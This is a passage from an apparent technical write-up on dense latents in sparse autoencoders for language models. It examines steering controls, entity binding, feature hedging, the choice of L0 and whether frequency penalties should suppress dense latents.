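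The next table extends the calculation to the two reported scores. With a minimum of 40 flips, the smallest counts that round to 76.5% and 81.5% are 39 of 51 and 44 of 54. The last column assumes 50 eligible pairs in each of the model's 26 layers. That is probably far too many, since it assumes every layer has as many dense latents as the final layer.

| Correct flips | Probability for one useless pair | Expected number among 100 | Expected number among 1,300 |
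|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 (75%) | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 1.4 |
| 39 of 51 (76.5%) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 44 of 54 (81.5%) | 0.0000017 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |

Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the pair at 81.5%, even with a generous allowance for selection. A score just above the 75% cut-off is much weaker evidence about any single pair. The calculation treats flips as independent, although two flips on the same text share a prompt and a set of example phrases.

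Testing the chosen pairs on new texts would remove the selection problem. It would also be cheap, since Sun and colleagues spent less than $20 on all their language-model judging.

### Why a fixed meaning could also produce correct flips

A score above 50% shows that the direction influences the continuation, but not that the direction's meaning changes from text to text. Suppose again that the pair 7541/2009 always separates background from events. Steering toward events would make the model continue the casino text with the search for a buyer and the other text with the press conference. Since the judge compares each continuation with phrases from the same text, both flips would count as correct.

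Even a random direction might score above 50%. Activations in some passages of a text lie further along the direction than others, and adding the direction to the last token's activation makes it more like the activations in those passages. Attention heads might then copy more from those passages. Sun and colleagues report reliable shifts only for several pairs in the middle layers, which suggests that not every direction produces a reliable shift. Random directions with the same variance as the dense pairs would be a better comparison, but Sun and colleagues don't report one.

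General research on steering gives another reason for that control. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) steered four open models, including Gemma 2 9B, toward 50 concepts. At strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to tokens that were already among the most probable 2.5% before steering. Random directions produced the same pattern, so they attribute the pattern mainly to the context rather than the direction.

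We should therefore expect steering with almost any direction to produce continuations that bring up ideas from their own prompts. But the limit is looser than it sounds, because 2.5% of Gemma 2's vocabulary is about 6,400 tokens, which is enough to write about many subjects, and small changes in probability can accumulate over a long continuation.

Shafran and Geva also calculated which direction would most increase a concept's probability at a given point in a text. For most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in later layers. A direction from one text retained at most about 40% of its alignment with the concept in another. In some contexts, adding a concept's direction suppressed the concept. Because the effects of directions for ordinary concepts also vary between texts, a varying effect is by itself poor evidence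 that a direction's meaning varies.

### Judging against examples from other texts

Sun and colleagues also had Gemini compare the continuations with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, Gemini's verdict was "unclear" 2.4% to 5.1% of the time with phrases from the same text and 53% to 80% of the time with phrases from other texts. For the pair 7541/2009, the share of "unclear" verdicts rose from 4.3% to 71.1%.

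They take this as support for context dependence, and it is evidence against these latents having an obvious fixed meaning. If latent 7541 meant "healthcare" everywhere, steering toward it from any text should produce continuations that resemble healthcare passages. But the comparison is weaker evidence against fixed meanings that are harder to recognise. The continuation of an article about a casino will probably still be about the casino, while the phrases from other texts will be about bands, novels and hospitals. To match them, the judge has to notice a property they share despite their completely different subjects.

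A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of September 2025 suggests that long prompts make this harder. Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee compared the features active in unrelated English and French texts. The texts' first sentences shared more features than their last ones, which they attribute to the model building a richer representation as a text goes on. The continuations in the steering experiment came after at least 400 tokens, so they may have had little in common with phrases from other texts, whichever latent the experimenters chose.

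An ordinary sparse latent might look just as unclear under these conditions, and Sun and colleagues report no such control. An experimenter could test this with two sparse latents that have well-established labels and are both active in the same passage, steering toward each at twice its earlier activation and using the same judge. A latent for sentence position would also be useful, because its meaning is fixed but hard to see in a short phrase. The published contrast would be much stronger evidence if "unclear" verdicts stayed near 5% for the sparse latents and rose to 70% only for the dense pairs, but it would be no evidence if they rose to 70% for all of them.

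The low rate for phrases from the same text needs a baseline too. Most continuations of an article resemble some part of that article, so the judge may find a clear match even if steering had no effect.

The clear verdicts could be the most useful part of the data. For the layer 13 pair 12613/7655, the judge gave a clear verdict in about 47% of the comparisons with other texts. If those verdicts matched the steering direction well over half the time, the pair would have some meaning that carries over between texts. If they matched only half the time, while the same continuations matched phrases from their own text 75% of the time, it would be hard to argue that the pair has a fixed meaning.

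Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might instead represent general properties that are abstract and hard to interpret, and that this is difficult to rule out. They prefer the binding hypothesis mainly because steering brought up such specific ideas from the text. But steered text depends so much on its prompt that the missing controls are needed to support this argument.

### How models bind entities to attributes

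Language models use directions with a fixed role and changing content, at least in simple prompts, which makes the hypothesis more plausible. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies prompts which state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then ask where Bob lives. To answer, a model must track which person goes with which country.

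Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model attaches an abstract label, which they call a binding ID, to both members of a pair. It then answers by looking for the attribute with the same label as the person in the question. In their account, the label is a vector that the model adds to the representation of the content:

$$\Gamma_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

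Here $f_E(e)$ represents the entity, such as Alice, and $f_A(a)$ the attribute, such as France. The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ mark the $k$th pair and do not depend on which entity and attribute it contains.

They estimated the difference between the vectors for the first and second pairs by averaging over many prompts, then used it to exchange the labels in LLaMA 30B while leaving the content unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, exchanging the attributes' labels should make the model say that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

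| Labels exchanged | First entity | Second entity | Same test with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | – |
| Attributes only | 0% | 3% | 98% and 100% |
| Entities only | 0% | 1% | 98% and 100% |
| Both | 97% | 99% | 97% and 100% |

The last row is the most convincing because it shows that the vectors can't have worked just by damaging the representation. Exchanging both sets of labels changes the activations as much as the two single exchanges together, but it restores the right answers because the labels match again. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and vectors from one task worked in other tasks. They also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

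Later studies found similar signals in small subspaces. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) describes a subspace that encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear and that affects the model's answers. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a subspace whose structure persisted when a text was reworded, as long as the entities and relations kept their places. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) looks for a different kind of index, one that marks the part of the discourse in which a statement holds.

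A binding ID has a fixed role ("second pair") but no fixed content. A context-binding latent might work the same way, but mark stretches of text instead of single words. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, binding information gathers at the last token in layers 16 to 18. The 11 highest-scoring dense pairs are in roughly the same range, layers 12 to 17.

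But binding experiments use short, artificial prompts in which it is obvious what belongs to what, while the dense latents fire on ordinary prose. When a prompt contained 20 groups of entities, the positional signal determined the model's answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. A dense pair that used such a signal might therefore separate two topics well but fail to separate ten in a single article.

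In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, with every character showing one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, on a middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The probe could learn several sets of directions for the same traits. It learned one set for the character the text was currently describing and another for the previous character, and the two sets were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11).

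So this model has one direction for "the current character is brave" and another for "the previous character is brave", rather than a single "brave" direction whose owner varies freely. Each has a fixed content, and the text determines which character it refers to, much as the word "here" has a fixed meaning but refers to different places. In conversations, too, the slots followed the order of descriptions, and none belonged to the user or the assistant throughout. A context-binding latent would instead have a fixed role and varying content. Both kinds of direction would look context-dependent to someone who labelled them by the character or topic they pick out.

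Bogdan and Lindsey also found that the model does not use everything a probe can read. The directions for the previous character contained enough information to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", but the model relied only on those for the current character. The same gap appears when a prompt gives familiar words a new structure. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), the prompt lists words in the order of a random walk over a grid or ring. With enough context, the words' representations came to match its layout. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often can't apply such representations flexibly. A dense latent might likewise track the topic of every text without the model using it for that purpose, so correlations with topic need support from interventions.

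Researchers have begun to run such interventions on SAE latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected small sets of "pointer-like" latents that recur across tasks where the answer is in the prompt. Ablating a set together reduced accuracy more than ablating a matched random set. A latent of this kind may fire on every copying prompt and play the same role each time, yet affect different output tokens depending on which token the model has to copy.

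### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Binding IDs never had content of their own, but other experiments start with a direction whose content is clear in short prompts and follow it through a longer context. As described earlier, Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B reversed on questions about consciousness after a conversation about it.

A simple explanation would be that the direction represents the answer the model is about to give, not what is true. A short prompt saying that today is "opposite day" reversed both a factuality direction and an ethics direction. The true answer and the expected answer differ in opposite-day prompts, so a new factuality direction was fitted on data that included them. The new direction still reversed during longer conversations.

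The reversals seem to follow the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the direction switched back and forth as the speaker changed. It changed much less after stories clearly presented as science fiction. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes are consistent with role play and don't require a change in the model's underlying knowledge. They also warn that common interpretations of SAEs assume a feature keeps its meaning throughout a text, an assumption their results give reason to doubt.

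The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers fitted a direction on the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the model would say "yes". Without a preceding conversation, adding this vector made the model say "yes" more often to questions about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions. After a conversation in which the model had endorsed chakras and called itself a god, adding the same vector made it say "no" more often. The vector kept its original effect in the conversation about consciousness, so the reversal happened in only one of two cases. The researchers tested only a small number of conversations and concepts.

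Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions for concepts such as correctness, safety and social bias actually track the total probability the model assigns to each answer across all its wordings. The correct answer is usually also the most probable one, so the direction seems to represent correctness. When a wrong answer is more probable, the direction appears to reverse, but on this account its meaning hasn't changed.

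They tested this by separating correctness from probability. They trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled only by which answer the model gave a higher probability. These probes still picked out correct answers to new questions, and on two of the datasets they outperformed a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability. They also built a steering vector for Gemma 3 4B that was meant to favour correct answers. It favoured whichever answer the model was already more likely to give, even when that answer was wrong.

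This fits part of what Lampinen and colleagues saw. Their model answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly without a conversation and none after it, so its preferred answers changed along with the direction. But with the opposite-day prompt, the model answered only 12% of general factual questions correctly. A direction that tracked only the preferred answer would have misclassified most of those examples, and the new factuality direction was fitted to classify them correctly. Perhaps that direction combines truth and preference, and long conversations change how much each contributes.

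Neither study examined SAE latents, dense or otherwise, but they suggest that a direction that seems to change its meaning may have a single meaning under a description nobody has tried. For a dense pair, candidate descriptions include "background or event", "what the text will discuss next" and "the more expected of two continuations". Researchers can test each one on new texts before concluding that the pair's meaning changes with context.

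### Changing the order of the topics

To separate these possibilities, an experimenter can write texts with two independent passages and present them in both orders. Suppose the casino's history comes first and the search for a buyer second, and latent 7541 fires on the history and latent 2009 on the search. The experimenter then swaps the passages, editing only the words that link them.

| What the pair tracks | History first | Search first |
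|---|---|---|
| Background or event | 7541 on the history | 7541 on the history |
| First or second topic | 7541 on the history | 7541 on the search |
| The topic with most space in the text | 7541 on the longer passage | 7541 on the longer passage |

Varying the length of each passage distinguishes the first possibility from the third. Repeating the test with many subjects guards against a coincidence in any one subject, and the sentence-transplant test described earlier can show whether a topic's role matters when its wording stays the same. Pairs that failed the tests for position should be excluded beforehand, because a position latent would also respond to the change of order.

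If a pair passes, the exchange that Feng and Steinhardt performed on binding IDs can show whether the model uses it. The experimenter would take texts about two people, end each with an ambiguous "She", and set the pair's signed coefficient on that last token to its average value in the passage about the other person. If the direction is a register for the active topic, the model should continue with the other person, whatever names and facts the text contains. Equally large changes along random directions should leave the continuation mostly unchanged.

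## Testing for a mixture of unrelated features

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found in Gemma 2 2B. They suspect that some of the rest may be noisy sums of sparse features, but they call distinguishing such sums from true dense features an open challenge. A latent that fails every other test may still track a property that nobody has tested for, so those failures don't show that it is a mixture. Positive evidence would be a list of sparse features, each of which activates the latent whatever text it occurs in. Rotated axes also combine several signals, but those signals are dense.

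### How a narrow dictionary merges correlated features

One way to get a mixture is feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents adds part of a feature that has no latent of its own to a latent for something else. *Feature Hedging* demonstrates this with two features and one latent. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $f_2$ occurs only together with $f_1$. On 30% of tokens $f_1$ occurs alone, and on 10% both occur. The latent's encoder and decoder vectors both equal

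$$l = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$$

When $f_1$ occurs alone, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. When both occur, it is $1 - \sin 2\theta$. The average error is therefore

$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

and it is lowest where $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.1 / 0.3$, at about 17 degrees. The table adds two other cases.

| $f_1$ alone | Both | Best latent | Its error | Error if the latent is exactly $f_1$ |
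|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | $0.96f_1 + 0.29f_2$ | 0.070 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 30% | $0.76f_1 + 0.65f_2$ | 0.046 | 0.300 |
| 39.6% | 0.4% | $1.00f_1 + 0.01f_2$ | 0.00396 | 0.00400 |

In every row, the latent that matches a real feature has a higher error than the mixed one. A sparsity penalty doesn't correct this, because the mixed latent fires on the same tokens as a pure one. Trained SAEs fit the formula. When $f_1$ occurred on 25% of samples and $f_2$ on a fifth of those, the latent contained about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$, close to the formula's value of 0.24.

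If $f_2$ tends to occur without $f_1$, the latent gains a negative component of $f_2$. If the two are independent, the latent contains no $f_2$, and the decoder bias gains a small component of it instead. Hedging therefore merges features that are statistically related, though their meanings may be unrelated.

Hedging can also raise density. In another experiment, $f_2$ occurred on 10% of the samples that lacked $f_1$. A latent for $f_1$ that also responds weakly to $f_2$ could fire on 32.5% of samples instead of 25%. In this experiment, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented the latent from mixing the two features.

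In the last row of the table, a feature that accompanies $f_1$ on only 1% of its tokens contributes almost nothing to the latent. This suggests that, in this simple setting, hedging produces a latent with one dominant feature and a tail of weaker ones, not an even mixture of a hundred rare features. An even mixture is more likely if the rare features share a common component, as in the earlier example of 50 features.

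To measure hedging in real SAEs, the experimenters added 64 latents to SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, then continued training both the expanded SAEs and unmodified copies on the same tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder vector should lose that part. They therefore measured how much the old latents' decoder vectors differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. Most of the evidence on dense latents comes from SAEs with 16,384 latents.

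### How the wrong L0 mixes features

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if its L0, the average number of latents active per sample, is too low or too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* using artificial data. In their smallest example, five features each occurred on 40% of samples, so the true L0 was 2, and the first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five perfectly. They then started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because their SAEs fix only the average number of active latents across a batch. The latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, they each acquired a negative component of it.

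A calculation with two features shows why. Suppose $f_1$ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and only one latent can be active at a time. Two latents that match the features exactly have an average error of 0.4, because the SAE misses $f_2$ whenever both features occur. If the first latent instead mixes $f_1$ and $f_2$ in proportions of 60 to 40, and the second still matches $f_2$, the error falls to 0.154.

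Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that in a TopK SAE without biases, training moves away from the correct latents whenever some inputs contain more than *K* features. This holds even if the features are uncorrelated. But in their trained SAEs, uncorrelated features didn't mix, perhaps because the decoder bias supplied the average of what was missing.

A larger example had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst affected. This SAE's reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct latents at the same L0, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would mean choosing the wrong features. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were correct.

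In a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors, which should rise when many latents contain part of the same feature. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate a correct L0 of about 200 to 250. Classifiers that used only 16 latents also recognised known concepts best when the SAE's L0 was roughly in this range. Most open SAEs have an L0 below 100, so many of the dense latents that people look up may contain parts of correlated features.

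The estimate is rough. In some layers the average is nearly flat over a wide range, so it is better for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. An SAE with only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features did best with an L0 near 7.6 instead of 11.

There may be no single L0 that suits every latent. In layer 12, most projections of the activations onto the decoder vectors were closer to zero at an L0 of 750 than at 200, which suggests less mixing, but some projections formed a separate group of large values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others.

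### Interpretability falls as density rises

If many dense latents are mixtures, dense latents should be harder to explain than sparse ones. In a Google DeepMind post of March 2025, Smith and colleagues studied SAEs with 131,000 latents for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They found that latents that fired more often had lower explanation scores at every level of sparsity. Each score measured how well a language model could use a latent's explanation to rank new passages by the latent's highest activation in each.

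Part of this trend may come from the scoring task. A latent that fires independently on 10% of tokens is active somewhere in 97% of 32-token passages, while one with a density of 0.00076 is active in about 2%. The model can score well on the sparse latent by recognising whether the topic is present, but on the dense latent it has to judge how strong the activation is.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found similar evidence in Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures (*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*). Their SAEs had 2,048 latents with *K* = 256, so the average latent was active on 12.5% of residues, the amino acids in a protein chain. They abandoned an early comparison because it had drawn on frequently active latents, "where almost no latent is crisply interpretable".

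They then chose less active latents and gave a language model five stretches of protein at a time, four that activated the latent and one intruder that did not. A latent passed if the model found the intruder at least half the time (chance was 20%), and only 17 of 141 did. Across all trials, the model was right 34.3% of the time, slightly less often than a simple rule that compared the highlighted amino acids (36.3%). "Interpretable" therefore largely meant "active on one kind of amino acid". The most common amino acid makes up only about a tenth of residues, so a latent that fires on a much larger share can't respond to one kind alone. It might still mark something real, such as a helix.

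The decline in interpretability is weak evidence for mixtures, because a direction that regulates entropy or marks a different topic in each text would also get a low interpretability score.

### Weighting scores by frequency

The usual way to rate a whole SAE is to average the scores of its latents, which gives dense latents almost no weight. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pathological SAE that has $M$ latents and an $N$-dimensional input, with $M$ much larger than $N$. All but $N$ of the latents respond to specific pairs of adjacent tokens, and the remaining $N$ reconstruct everything else without being interpretable. They recommend weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by its density $f_i$:

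$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Suppose $M$ is 131,072 and $N$ is 2,304. The token-pair latents score 0.9 each, and the others score 0 and fire on half of all tokens. The ordinary average is 0.88. The weighted score, which averages over only the active latents, is below 0.001 because at most one token-pair latent is active on a token, compared with an average of 1,152 of the others. The weighted score is the one that matters to someone using the SAE to explain a piece of text.

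The weighting also changed the results for real SAEs. Weighted scores fell as L0 rose for nearly every kind of SAE, while ordinary averages showed no clear pattern. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's advice to use a higher L0, because a higher L0 can give a known concept a cleaner latent while also adding dense latents that are hard to explain. A low weighted score also doesn't show whether those dense latents are mixtures.

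### Adding latents to the dictionary

A more direct test is to add latents to an existing SAE and check whether they take over parts of the dense latent. This is better than training a wider SAE from scratch because the dense latent remains identifiable. *Feature Hedging* added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent came to respond to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent whose decoder vector lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets. If a dense latent is a mixture, its decoder vector should also lose parts to the new latents, which should be easier to interpret.

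A generic direction can also seem to break up because of feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for US cities and another for New York. It can use one fewer active latent on "New York" by adding the city direction to the New York latent's decoder vector and turning the city latent off there. As the dictionary grows, more narrow latents absorb the city direction and the broad latent's density falls, although the model's own feature hasn't changed. The broad latent's vectors help distinguish absorption from the removal of a hedged part, because absorption changes only the encoder vector, while removal also changes the decoder vector.

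A context-dependent direction could also split into separate latents for the main topics of recipes, court reports and other kinds of text. These latents would look like the parts of a mixture unless someone tested them by changing the context, for example by moving a sentence about sauce into a court report.

### Changing L0

To test whether a low L0 caused the mixing, an experimenter should train a new SAE with a higher L0 from the start, not raise the L0 partway through training. In the artificial data with a true L0 of 11, SAEs that started at 2 and moved to 11 kept many incorrect latents, while those that started at 20 recovered the correct ones. The experimenter should then find the new SAE's closest match to the dense latent and check whether some features mixed into the original are missing from the match and have separate latents instead.

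But a low L0 also mixes other features into latents for real dense features. A latent for position might contain some of the features common at the beginnings of texts, and a latent for the main topic might contain some of the most common topics. Both would lose those parts at a higher L0, but a generic direction should still predict its property, and a context-dependent direction should keep its role. Density is a poor guide here because a higher L0 lets more latents fire on each token.

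A latent that persists when L0 changes isn't necessarily a single feature, since the unexplained latents along the first principal component also persisted.

### Explaining weak and strong activations separately

If a latent is hedging, it should respond strongly to its main feature and weakly to the others. An explanation based on the strongest activations could then be accurate but cover few of the tokens on which a dense latent fires. To address this, researchers can write separate explanations for strong and weak activations, then test each on both groups.

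Jedryszek and Crook found two latents that differ in how specific they are to one amino acid. At a threshold of 15% of its maximum activation, the first fired on half of all leucines, and 67% of its activity was on leucine. The second fired on half of all glutamines, but only 8% of its activity was on glutamine. At a threshold of 60%, leucine accounted for 100% of the first latent's activity and glutamine for 65% of the second's, so the glutamine label looked much more accurate for strong activations than for weak ones.

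Single features can produce this pattern too. The Arabic latent described earlier was active mostly on other text when its activation was weak, yet nobody considers it a mixture of equal parts. Overlap with other directions adds weak activity to almost any latent. A generic direction might be easy to recognise only at its extremes, such as the end of a long sentence. A context-dependent direction might respond strongly to its main topic and weakly to related ones. Weak activations are evidence for a mixture only if they fall into specific groups that recur in new texts, and if this grouping is clearer than in well-understood latents at the same relative strength.

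### Decomposing the decoder vector

The decoder vector $d$ of a mixture should be close to a weighted sum of a few vectors from a wider SAE:

$$d \approx \sum_{j \in S} a_j\, d_j$$

The set $S$ should be small. Some of the weights $a_j$ may be negative, since hedging can subtract features as well as add them. A large dictionary will partly match any vector. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best ten of 65,536 random vectors would account for about 6% of the squared length of $d$, so a real decomposition should account for far more.

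Even a very good fit can be misleading if the narrow latents contain a broad feature, as absorption predicts. Suppose each narrow latent has the vector $0.6u + 0.8v_i$, where $u$ is a single generic feature and the $v_i$ are perpendicular to it and to each other. The sum of ten such vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with $u$. The latent for $u$ would look like a mixture of ten features, although it represents only the one feature that the ten narrow latents share. Latents for particular main topics could share a context-dependent direction in the same way.

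The latent's activity on new texts can help to separate these cases. An experimenter can select the tokens on which none of the supposed parts is active. A mixture of those parts should be inactive on these tokens, but a latent for $u$ should still fire on those where $u$ occurs. If the latent does fire, it could still be a mixture, because the dictionary may lack some of the parts. The experimenter should therefore add more latents to the dictionary and check whether this unexplained activity shrinks.

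## Deciding whether to suppress dense latents in training

Anyone who trains an SAE can add a penalty that keeps its latents from becoming dense. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the dense latents are. If they are artifacts or mixtures, the SAE will be easier to use without them. But the penalty doesn't change the model, so if the model carries a real dense signal, the SAE has to represent it in a less obvious way or leave it out of the reconstruction.

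### Why an L0 penalty allows dense latents

Suppose a batch has $B$ tokens, the SAE has $M$ latents, and latent $i$ has density $p_i$ in the batch. The average L0 penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\lVert f(x_t)\rVert_0 \;=\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i \;=\; \lambda M\bar p$$

because counting the active latents on each token gives the same total as counting the active tokens for each latent. This confirms the earlier point that the penalty depends only on the average density, $\bar p$. Smith and colleagues note that much the same holds for TopK SAEs, where *K* fixes this total. Here are two dictionaries of 131,072 latents:

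| Dictionary | Dense latents | Other latents | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | None | 131,072 with a density of 0.00076 | 100 |
| Uneven | 100 with a density of 0.4 | 130,972 with a density of 0.00046 | 100 |

Two sparse autoencoders can have the same average number of active latents per token even if one has a few dense latents and the other's latents all fire at similar rates. An L0 penalty is the same for both, so training favours whichever reconstructs the activations better. That will often be the one with dense latents, because a latent along a direction that varies on most tokens can remove a lot of error.

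### The quadratic-frequency penalty

In the same post of March 2025, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith add a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. The penalty has the form

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(p_i+\frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency scale. For latents much rarer than $p_0$, the first term dominates and the penalty is nearly the same as L0. For latents much more frequent than $p_0$, the second term dominates. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the sum is 100.8 for the even dictionary and 260 for the uneven one. Firing on one more token costs a latent with a density of 0.4 about nine times as much as it costs a very rare latent.

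They considered using only the squared term, which would need no frequency scale. The average of $p_i^2$ equals $\bar p^2$ plus the variance of the densities, so minimizing it at a given L0 would push all latents toward the same density. This would remove very rare latents as well as very frequent ones, and rare latents are often the specific ones people want.

Returning to an L1 penalty might also prevent dense latents. One of the developers of JumpReLU SAEs guessed that it would in a discussion of *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, but had not checked. However, L1 gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

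Smith and colleagues tested the quadratic-frequency penalty on their 131,000-latent SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They tried two frequency scales, aiming to suppress latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. The penalty removed most of these latents and left the rest of the density distribution nearly unchanged. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with a plain L0 penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

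The effect on interpretability was less clear. When the researchers weighted explanation scores by density, the new SAEs tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs scored highest at low L0. Above a certain L0, the new SAEs became more interpretable as L0 rose, which the researchers had no good explanation for. They did not test the SAEs extensively on practical tasks such as steering.

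The suppressed latents may have been important even though reconstruction got only slightly worse. In a JumpReLU SAE, the penalty acts through the latents' thresholds, so the simplest way for a latent to become less dense is to stop firing on weak values. Suppose a signal in the model follows a normal distribution and a latent fires on the top 40% of its values. If the threshold rises until the latent fires on only the top 10%, the latent no longer counts as dense, although the signal itself hasn't changed. The latent still captures about 65% of the squared signal that it captured before.

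### The dispute over removal

Smith and colleagues worry that a dense latent might split into rarer ones, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". The formula gives a lower sum after such a split. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent with a density of 0.4 contributes 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0 to the sum. Eight latents that share its decoder vector and divide its tokens equally contribute 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The reconstruction and L0 are the same in both cases, so training favors splitting the latent even if the pieces have no separate meaning.

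For example, a latent that tracks distance from the last full stop could split into latents for "late in a sentence of a contract", "late in a sentence of a news report" and so on. Explainers might label these "contracts" and "news reports" and get good scores, even though the labels omit the distance signal that all of these latents share.

A reader of the post similarly objected that dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace or of a common feature with several dimensions. If so, they should activate often and might well look uninterpretable. Splitting them could then raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. The comparison of seeds in *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives this objection some support, but only as a reason to preserve the subspace, not any particular set of latents.

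The reader also asked why the spread of densities should matter. The usual sparsity penalty at least relates to a clear mathematical goal, describing each activation briefly. By that standard, dense latents can be an advantage. If the latents fire independently, recording which ones are active takes about 1,180 bits per token for the even dictionary above and about 850 for the uneven one, because a common event takes fewer bits to record than a rare one.

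The researchers replied that a harmful split was plausible and that they were offering the penalty as a proof of concept. They also argued that a training procedure can be ad hoc as long as the evaluation measures what people care about, since such methods have long worked well in machine learning. The reader accepted the principle but doubted that automated interpretation scores measure what people care about. That doubt seems justified here, because the split in the contracts example would probably raise the scores.

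Sun and colleagues argue more directly against removing dense latents. They say their results challenge efforts to eliminate these latents with ad hoc penalties, and they call for methods that can find features that aren't sparse. Their suggestions include reserving part of the SAE for dense subspaces and looking for sparsity elsewhere, such as in the connections between latents or in the parts of the model's weights that each input uses. The two sides of this disagreement overlap, since Rajamanoharan worked on both the penalty and this paper.

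Their case is strongest for the types of latent they could explain, such as those for position and entropy, and weaker for the rest, which make up more than half. Some SAEs also clearly have too many frequent latents. The most extreme example in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) is a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model, in which 10.18% of the latents fire more than 90% of the time. This group alone contributes more than 900 active latents on the average token for every 10,000 in the dictionary, so the SAE is hardly sparse, whatever its latents mean.

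An older experiment also supports removing dense latents. In *Remove high-frequency features from 0_8192 layer 3*, the experimenter deleted the 2,041 latents with a density above 0.038 from a trained dictionary of 8,192. This brought L0 down to just below 40. Compared with a dictionary of 32,768 latents trained to the same L0, the pruned dictionary reconstructed the activations less accurately but preserved the model's predictions slightly better, recovering 77.9% of the loss. The experimenter suggested that frequent latents often help reconstruct parts of the activations that don't affect the model's computation. But the cut-off was well below 0.1, so the experiment removed a quarter of the dictionary, and the result may not hold for removing only the densest latents.

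The most direct way to decide whether to suppress a particular latent is to train two SAEs on the same data with the same seed, one with the frequency penalty and one without, and see what happens to the latent under the penalty. The table lists the main possible outcomes.

| What the penalty did | What the second SAE contains |
|---|---|
| Separated a mixture | Latents with different decoder vectors and clear labels, which together account for the old latent's activity |
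| Broke up a real signal | Several latents with similar decoder vectors, whose summed activity still follows the old latent |
| Raised the threshold | One latent with the same decoder vector, active only where the old one was strong |
| Removed the signal | No replacement, and a larger reconstruction error along the old decoder vector |

Only the first outcome is a clear improvement. The fourth may be acceptable if ablating the direction hardly changes the model's predictions. In the second and third cases, the SAE still contains the signal but makes it harder to recognise. Anyone who has shown that a latent tracks position, for example, can repeat that test on the summed activity of the latents that replaced it.

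### Studying dense latents with Gemma Scope 2

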